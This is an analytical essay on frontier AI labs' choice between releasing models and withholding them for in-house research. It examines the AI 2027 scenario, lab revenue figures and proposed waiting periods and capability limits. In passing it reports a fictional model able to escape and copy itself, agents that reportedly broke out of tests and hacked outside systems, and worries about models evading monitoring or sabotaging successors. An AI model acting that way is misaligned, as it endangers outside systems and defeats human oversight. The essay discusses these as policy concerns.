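Other models do include income during the race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams split the market for their current products each round in proportion to how fast they develop. The race ends after a set number of steps, and short races behave differently from long ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same basic game. The number of steps works much like *D*. In both games, a team that skips safety precautions develops faster and takes more of the market, but it earns nothing if others find out.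 Neither game includes the sales a lab loses when it takes chips from customers.

A lab may also learn from its rivals' releases. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares laboratories that keep most improvements to themselves with groups that exchange them. In one example, none of the three developers could sustain acceleration alone, but each one's improvements made the others' research more productive. If one lab withheld its improvements and this led the others to do the same, all of them could end up with a smaller *s*. The paper's settings are illustrative, so it shows only that this could happen.

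*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* addresses matching most directly. In its model, two developers never release in the same month, because each does better by jumping ahead or falling back than by keeping pace. When a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of annual revenue, each developer releases one to two months after its rival, and the lead changes hands eight to twelve times a year. When it costs 4% to 6%, they wait five to six months. If research time becomes more valuable, preparing a launch costs more, so labs in this model would respond to each other more slowly but keep releasing.

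## How does AI 2027 treat the choice, and does its reasoning hold?

OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027, keeps its best models to itself for most of 2027 and pays for its computing power by selling weaker ones. But it never completely stops matching its rivals' releases. When they catch up with its public models, or come close, it releases a better one.

The scenario's revenue figures look realistic given sales in 2026. Its case for withholding new models is weaker, because OpenBrain could probably have sold a small version of each one without slowing its research much.

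### What OpenBrain releases

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain from 2025 to the end of 2027. OpenBrain's rivals start 3 to 9 months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He and his coauthors call the story a prediction and say they don't recommend what OpenBrain does.

The progress multiplier in the table is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI than without it. With Agent-1, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it otherwise would in a week and a half.

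| Model | In-house | Progress multiplier | Public release | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | By late 2025 | Not given | Already public in late 2025 | Not given |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 | Early 2026, then the cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 | Rivals had matched or passed Agent-0, and later seemed to be catching up again |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | None | Officially danger, but really to concentrate on research |
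| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 in March, 10 by June | Only Agent-3-mini, in July 2027 | Rivals released models close to what OpenBrain had in January |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | None before the story splits into two endings | Not given |

OpenBrain first holds back a finished model in January 2027. Its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape from the company and copy itself, which gives OpenBrain a respectable reason not to sell it. AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks and adds that OpenBrain wants to focus on its own research. A footnote says that Agent-2 is still improving quickly with further training, and that labs often spend a few months testing a model before they release it. These are ordinary reasons for a delay, so OpenBrain's behaviour is unusual only from about the spring. In May it still has no plans to release Agent-2 or Agent-3.

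OpenBrain also hides what Agent-2 can do. Apart from spies, only about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know. AI safety experts had warned for years that automated AI research was dangerous because it could advance faster than humans could supervise it, and OpenBrain uses their warning as an excuse for not informing the public. Despite the secrecy, China steals the model in February.

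In July, trailing American companies release models nearly as good as OpenBrain's automated coder from January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, a model distilled from Agent-3. It costs a tenth as much to run, so it doesn't take many chips away from research. Outside evaluators get it only a week before launch, and their early results suggest that it could help amateurs build a biological weapon if anyone stole the weights. OpenBrain cited danger in January but releases Agent-3-mini even though evaluators consider it extremely dangerous, so competition seems to matter more to the company than safety in both decisions.

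OpenBrain's research is so fast that it can release a model much weaker than its strongest one and still have the best product on the market. In July its rivals are about six months behind. But in those six months OpenBrain's algorithms improved at 3 times the human pace in January and February, 4 times from March to May, and up to 10 times in June. That is roughly 6 + 12 + 10 = 28 months of progress at the human pace.

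The plan would fail against a closer rival. A company only six weeks behind would have a model like Agent-3 by July, and Agent-3-mini might lose to it. The leading labs of 2026 were often about six weeks apart.

### What pays for the chips

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates what OpenBrain earns and spends. In its projections, investors have to fund the shortfall until 2025, after which sales exceed the cost of computing.

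| Year | Revenue | Computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion |

The figures aren't entirely consistent. The main text of *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at only $35 billion, which would leave the company $5 billion short. Dean's quarterly spending figures for 2027 also add up to $120 billion rather than $100 billion, though sales would still cover it.

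AI 2027 has OpenBrain's revenue triple in 2027 even though the company is withholding its best models. Customers' share of its chips falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% at the end of 2027, partly because it delays its frontier releases. But OpenBrain adds so many chips that the average number serving customers still grows by about 60% from 2026 to 2027. For revenue to triple, each of those chips would have to bring in nearly twice as much money as before. A cheap, very capable model such as Agent-3-mini could make that possible in the second half of the year, but in the first half OpenBrain has only older models to sell.

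FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* explains where the money might come from. The forecasters, who helped write parts of the scenario, looked for a way OpenAI could reach a run rate of about $100 billion by mid-2027. They settled on $99 billion, although the items in their table add up to $94.5 billion. In the table, consumers pay $14.5 billion and firms pay $17.4 billion for assistants that help their workers. The other $62.6 billion comes from agents that do whole jobs with little supervision, a business that brought in $0.5 billion in 2025.

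FutureSearch's target date is June 2027, the month before Agent-3-mini goes on sale, so the agent business would have to grow 125-fold on Agent-1 and its variants. That is awkward for the scenario, because it describes Agent-1 as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", and firms couldn't leave such a worker alone. But AI 2027 leaves small updates out of its story, so OpenBrain may be selling better versions of Agent-1 by then.

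The agents FutureSearch describes also include AI researchers for hire, some of which would work on AI itself. FutureSearch considers this group perhaps the most important for the scenario. But OpenBrain doesn't want its rivals to be able to hire these researchers. It could sell customer service agents and office assistants without giving away as much, and FutureSearch doesn't expect much growth from API sales anyway. The published summary doesn't split the $62.6 billion among the types of agent, so it's hard to tell how much OpenBrain would lose by keeping its AI researchers off the market.

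Real sales have nonetheless kept up with these forecasts. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, the same as OpenBrain's lower figure. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months, and at its October run rate of $81 billion a year, it would finish the year with about $53 billion, more than either OpenBrain figure.

The target for mid-2027 also looks reachable. Sam Altman hinted in late 2025 that OpenAI's revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). In a newer forecast, FutureSearch expects OpenAI's run rate to reach $63–68 billion at the end of 2026 and then grow by about 20–25% a quarter in the first half of 2027. At that pace, the run rate would be $91–106 billion by mid-2027.

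These sales show that a leading lab can earn as much as OpenBrain does, but both companies had strong models on the market when they earned the money. Anthropic's record second quarter, when it was holding back Mythos Preview, comes closest to OpenBrain's position, but OpenBrain sells old models for six months rather than three.

### How much does OpenBrain gain by withholding?

The multiplier of 50 compares OpenBrain's research with AI to its research without AI. OpenBrain could use Agent-4 for research while also selling it, so the multiplier alone isn't a reason to keep the model in-house. AI 2027 doesn't estimate how much selling Agent-4 would slow the research.

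Dean's figures allow a rough estimate for the third quarter of 2027, when Agent-4 arrives. Customers get 18% of the chips, down from 28% in 2026, and research experiments get 28%. Suppose that customers had kept their old share and that the experiments had lost the difference. The experiments would then have had 18% of the chips. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula, the larger share makes research faster by a factor of

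(28/18)^0.45 ≈ 1.22.

Without those extra chips, the multiplier would have been about 41 instead of 50. The formula may understate the loss, because AI 2027 describes OpenBrain as badly short of chips for experiments by this point. But even if OpenBrain's pace rose in direct proportion to its chips, the multiplier would still have been about 32, so most of the speedup comes from having Agent-4 rather than from the extra chips.

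The option of selling a small model makes withholding Agent-2 even harder to justify. OpenBrain launches Agent-3-mini, its most popular product, in July, yet the share of its chips serving customers falls slightly, from 19% in the second quarter to 18% in the third. If it can sell Agent-3-mini without giving customers a larger share of its chips, it could presumably have sold an "Agent-2-mini" in the spring. Preparing the launch would have taken some staff away from other work, but OpenBrain would have earned more money and been less likely to lose customers.

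A wish to keep such a model from its American rivals, or to delay a public reaction, would explain OpenBrain's silence better than the shortage of chips does. In May, government officials take some comfort that OpenBrain hasn't released its new models, because this puts off job losses.

The multiplier is also a poor measure of a lab's lead. If every lab had a multiplier of 3, they would all go three times as fast and stay the same number of months apart. OpenBrain pulls away because it has a higher multiplier and more chips than other labs. In August 2027, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25 times. DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab in the story, reaches 10 times with the help of a stolen model and is two months behind. By November, in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, DeepCent is three months behind.

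### Does the story assume its own payoff?

One critic argues that AI 2027 assumes the payoff that justifies OpenBrain's spending. In the story, OpenBrain spends tens of billions of dollars on AI that can do AI research, the AI turns out to be very good at it, and the resulting models bring in the money. The critic thinks nobody knows how much a somewhat better coding model would help researchers, and doubts it would help much. The critic's reason is that researchers can already queue as many experiments as they like on a cluster of chips, and a simple instruction in the code can stop one that has failed.

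A defender of the scenario replied that automated coders would let researchers try many more designs, keep track of the results and stop bad experiments early instead of letting them run overnight. In 2026, one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff now test far more ideas, which favours the defender's view.

AI 2027 addresses a similar objection to its revenue forecast of $140 billion for 2027. It asks whether the figure would still be implausible if AI became as capable as the scenario predicts. It concedes that $140 billion is a poor forecast without that condition.

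Their reply defends the number, but it means the forecast offers no reassurance to anyone who doubts that AI will improve so quickly, because the research speedup and the sales depend on the same capabilities. If those capabilities arrive late, OpenBrain loses both the speedup and the sales after it has ordered the chips.

Withholding models helps only if AI 2027 is right about the speed of progress. In the racing ending, OpenBrain gets from Agent-2 to superintelligence in 11 months, just inside the 13 months for which withholding helped in the basic break-even model. But AI 2027 considers it plausible that progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. At a fifth of the speed, getting to superintelligence would take 55 months, and a lab that stopped selling its best models at the start would probably fall behind long before the end.

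### What if Google were in the lead?

The same critic says the story would look very different if the leader were a company like Google, which would be much more likely to use a greatly improved model internally and much less likely to sell it directly to the public. OpenBrain resembles OpenAI, which has to sell models to pay its bills.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain stands for whichever company is in the lead, which could be Google. But Dean treats Google's AI work as if it were a separate start-up with its own revenue and costs. This leaves out the advertising income that would allow Google to wait. If Google had OpenBrain's lead, it could ignore its rivals' releases in July 2027 and keep even Agent-3-mini for its own products.

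The critic is probably right that Google could withhold a model for longer, but it is much less certain that Google would. It released its models when it was ahead in late 2025, though it had less to gain from waiting then.

### Is 2026 ahead of the story?

Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's measurements at Anthropic as running several months ahead of the scenario. To compare the two, one has to convert the progress multiplier, which covers only algorithms, into a speedup for AI progress as a whole. The authors assume that about half of ordinary progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. So

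overall speedup = (multiplier + 1)/2.

METR's central figures for October 2026 imply that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a multiplier of 2 × 1.8 − 1 = 2.6 in AI 2027's terms. In the scenario, Agent-1 eventually brings OpenBrain's multiplier to 2, and Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. Anthropic was therefore perhaps two or three months ahead of OpenBrain.

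Anthropic's overall pace may have risen by a factor of 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone sped Anthropic up by a factor of 1.24 to 2.6, which puts the company's multiplier between about 1.5 and 4.2. That range is wider than the gap between OpenBrain's multipliers in AI 2027, which are 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027.

Meanwhile, the AI 2027 team had become less confident in its dates. In July 2025 they added a note that their updated model put the arrival of a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does all of a lab's coding better and more cheaply than its best engineer, about a year and a half later than before. They still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of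 2030 for the superhuman coder. In December they corrected one of the scenario's capability curves, which they had drawn incorrectly.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, nine months before OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 in AI 2027. However, Anthropic published a long description of its model and gave many outside organisations access, whereas OpenBrain tells almost nobody. Dean had partly foreseen this kind of limited release, suggesting in a footnote that labs might sell early access to sensitive abilities, such as cyber defence, to companies and institutions willing to pay a high price.

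The real labs also lead less steadily than OpenBrain. OpenBrain stays ahead throughout the scenario, so it can choose when to answer its rivals, and its customers can never buy something better elsewhere for long. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had periods when the other's public models looked better, and Anthropic's sales growth slowed during one of them.

OpenBrain never has to worry about investors either. They appear mainly when they push its value to $1 trillion in 2025 and buy its shares in 2026. FutureSearch expects OpenAI to go public around mid-October 2027. If OpenAI followed OpenBrain's example, it would be holding back its best models in the months when it most needed to show strong sales.

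### If the money ran out

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published a scenario in which AI funding runs out. OpenBrain doesn't face this problem in AI 2027, but Dean's figures show how it would cope.

Suppose customers lose interest in OpenBrain's older models and its revenue run rate stays at the $50 billion Dean expects for the end of 2026. In the first half of 2027, the company would take in $25 billion and spend $45 billion on computing. It would have to find the other $20 billion elsewhere, as much as OpenAI has been struggling to raise in its latest funding round. In the second half, computing would cost $75 billion and the gap would grow to $50 billion. Salaries and other costs would add to the gap in both halves.

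If investors refused to pay, OpenBrain would have to give up at least 44% of its planned computing in the first half of the year and two thirds in the second, leaving it short of chips just as it needed them for Agent-3's and Agent-4's experiments. The obvious way to raise the money would be to sell Agent-2, which no rival could match until about July. OpenBrain would therefore release its best model months before a competitor forced it to.

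## Could laws or governments take the choice away?

No law in the US or the EU yet requires a lab to release a model or stops it from using an unreleased one to speed up its research. But governments can make either choice less attractive. A rule that delays or restricts only releases gives a lab another reason to keep its best model in-house. Extending the rule to in-house use makes withholding the model less rewarding.

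In November 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that would cover in-house models. Dwarkesh Patel went further in December and proposed that a lab release a model before using it to build the next one.

### Rules that apply only to releases

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. A lab that takes part might have to delay its sales by up to a month, but its researchers could use the model during that time. Taking part would add little delay if the lab already planned to spend that month on its own tests.

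That month the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5. The request to OpenAI applied to customers, so it made in-house use relatively more attractive. The order to Anthropic restricted in-house use too, because it applied to the company's foreign staff.

OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national safety rules, including evaluations that labs would have to complete before deploying a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). If "deploying" a model means releasing it publicly, a lab that expected a bad result could avoid the evaluation by keeping the model in-house and using it for research. If the word also covers in-house use, the lab would have to complete the evaluation either way.

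### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used in-house gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use.

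These duties probably don't reduce the gain from withholding by much. The summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't require the state to approve a model before staff use it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. SB 53 also requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so a lab that withholds one doesn't have to publish that report.

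Congress could override state laws like this one. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current revenue pace. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development.

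But these duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. According to its preamble, a model that a company uses only for internal processes generally doesn't count as on the market, unless those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights.

The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out and hacked other systems. One argument against this is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached computers outside the labs. The case for exempting ordinary research with a model that stays inside the lab is much stronger. If that research is exempt, the Act mostly burdens release, which gives labs some reason to withhold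 their models.

### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law that would treat in-house use much more like release. Parekh notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it in-house, and outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly an employee's access. The government could block in-house use as well as releases.

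The part that would most directly affect research speed is a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a lab couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If each model had to wait 90 days before starting work on the next, the cycle could run at most about four times a year, compared with up to 26 times with a 14-day wait.

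Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh, its researchers can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep releasing models.

To see how much research use a wait removes, suppose a lab finishes a new model every 120 days, and research goes at 2 times the old pace with the newest model and 1.8 times with the previous one. Both speeds are invented for this example.

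| Wait | Days researchers can use the lab's best model | Share of those days removed | Research progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 106 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 60 days | 60 | 50% | 5% |
| 90 days | 30 | 75% | 7.5% |

The loss of research progress is fairly small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait. They also still get 120 days with each new model, because its successor is delayed too. The loss would be greater if each model were a much better researcher than the last.

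A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If the lab finished a model every two months, a 90-day wait would prevent researchers from ever using the newest model for capability research. They would spend half their time with the previous model and half with the one before that.

A 90-day wait also gives a lab less reason to withhold a model. During the wait, a model the lab doesn't sell earns nothing and can't speed up capability research, though it can help with safety and security. The lab might as well sell it, if it has the chips and the model is safe enough. A 14-day wait adds little pressure to sell, because preparing a launch often takes longer than that.

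### Anthropic's other measures

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 technical staff, including some of the company's most senior capability researchers, are moving to safety and security work.

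Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. The pause has no fixed end, but the ban on using a new model for capability research lasts 14 days. After that, Anthropic's researchers could be using a model that customers can't buy, perhaps for months.

So measures meant to slow Anthropic down could also widen the gap between the models it uses in-house and those it has released. The Straits Times reports that the company has delayed full in-house deployment of one frontier model, which would narrow the gap in that case. But the published rules don't require the company to wait until it is ready to release a model before using it in-house.

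### Patel's condition

Patel would close this gap by requiring a model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days before a lab can use it to build a successor. A lab could take as long as it liked to prepare the release, but couldn't use the model for in-house AI research in the meantime. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for that research only if Fable, the safeguarded version of Mythos, had also been available to the public.

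This proposal would do the most of any to remove the research gain from withholding a model, because a lab could not use a model to build the next one unless it released the first. A lab that withheld a model would still save the staff time and chips that a release takes, but it would have to do its research with an older model.

The wait under Patel's rule would also be longer in practice, because it starts only when the model goes on sale. If a lab took six weeks to prepare a release, its researchers would have to wait 132 days after finishing the model. A lab that finishes a new model every 120 days would have completed the next one by then. Labs would therefore have a strong reason to prepare releases faster.

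That could be dangerous if they cut corners on safety. At present, delaying a risky release costs a lab sales, but its researchers can keep using the model. Under Patel's rule, the delay would hold up research too, so a lab in a close race might convince itself that its safeguards were good enough. A regulator with the power to block releases could prevent some of this, but each block would also stop the lab from using its best research tool.

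A release could also help competitors, even if public models refused to do frontier AI research, as Patel suggests.

A lab might also try to satisfy the rule with a weak version of its model. Fable is close to Mythos in ability, but OpenBrain's Agent-3-mini in AI 2027 is much weaker than Agent-3, the model it comes from. A law would have to define how similar the public and private versions must be.

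### Models that are too dangerous to sell

The model a lab most wants to use for research may be one it can't safely release. Patel responds that building a successor with a model is more dangerous than releasing it to the public, so a model unfit for release is also unfit for building a successor.

That seems right for a model that might pursue goals of its own, but it is less convincing for one that is dangerous mainly because it does what people ask. A stranger who found the right prompt might get such a model to help design a weapon, but a few thousand vetted and monitored employees are much less likely to try. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to catch misuse by customers, and a weakness in them doesn't necessarily mean the model would sabotage its successor.

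A model with strong hacking skills can also be very useful for defence. According to Parekh, Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei's wait would still allow this defensive use, and Patel's rule presumably would too, since it concerns building a successor.

But any rule based on the purpose of the work is hard to enforce. A model that fixes a crashing training job may be improving security, keeping equipment running or speeding up the next model. Amodei himself describes a spectrum that runs from routine tasks, such as writing code to filter data, to models building their successors without human help. Resident evaluators could check what agents were doing, but lawmakers would still have to decide where on that spectrum the ban begins.

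### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's proposals concern how capable models become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs use a common measure of how well a model predicts text. This measure, called perplexity or pretraining loss, falls as predictions improve.

OpenAI's proposal, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), would base limits on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people could better understand and monitor AI, for example because researchers had found a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. The proposal predicts further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. It gives neither a first limit nor a start date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026).

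Such a limit would apply to both private and public models, so a lab couldn't avoid it by not releasing a model. Labs would also have to reveal something about their private models. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's measurements gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

Davidmanheim objects that perplexity per token can't be compared directly between labs, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, so a rule against models with a loss below 0.70 would stop only the second. Labs could largely fix this by testing on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

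A more serious problem is that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The older OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to 吕. That difference is about a year's progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

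A lab could therefore stay under a loss limit and keep improving a private model by other means. Kaplan also thinks labs could alter training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He worries that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

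On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposed that labs show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism seems fair until someone specifies a threshold and who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

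### Are the measures strong enough?

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but thinks these are too short. Lifland reports the group's median estimates of how much each measure would delay AI that fully automates AI research and, after that, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
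| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Both estimates are very uncertain, and both assume the wait stays in place while AI speeds up research. For the longer wait, the group also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab might avoid it by improving its model in many small steps.

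The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the later training run can start with better methods. Amodei's description of the delay suggests a much larger effect, but he was describing the disadvantage of delaying in a close race.

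A lab that waits alone may set itself back without slowing the field much. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. In the basic break-even model, withholding brings the goal forward by at most 26 days. A 14-day wait that rivals didn't share could cancel about half of that gain.

A US law would bind Google and OpenAI as well, but not labs in China. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Losing two months would use up a sixth to a third of that lead, unless China slowed down too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions and that the US has other ways to slow China down.

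Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. He also favours limits on the computing power labs can use for AI research. Such limits could directly reduce the gain from withholding releases, because a lab already at its limit couldn't move chips from serving customers to research.

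### How a common limit could free the leader

A capability limit that applied to every lab could let a leading lab stop matching its rivals' releases even if AI didn't speed up its research. As an invented example, suppose the leader sells a model that scores 160 and has a private one that scores 170. Without a limit, its rivals might release models at 165, 175 and 185, and if the leader released nothing in response, the model it sells would end up 25 points behind.

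If no lab were allowed to go above 170, the leader could fall at most 10 points behind, and it could close that gap at any time by releasing the model it already has. It might still lose customers while it waited, but it could spend the time on safety or on making its models cheaper to run.

A waiting period wouldn't give the leader the same protection. It would slow rivals' research, but they could keep releasing better models, so the leader would still have to respond.

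The limit would have to cover private models too. If governments only stopped labs from releasing models above 170, the leader would no longer have to match rivals' releases, but it could keep improving its private models. It would then have more reason to race in-house, since rivals couldn't take its customers by releasing a model above 170.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination would let labs make time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. He warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Democrats' midterm victories could lead to new attempts at AI legislation, but 凤凰网 notes that President Trump has opposed broad limits on AI development.
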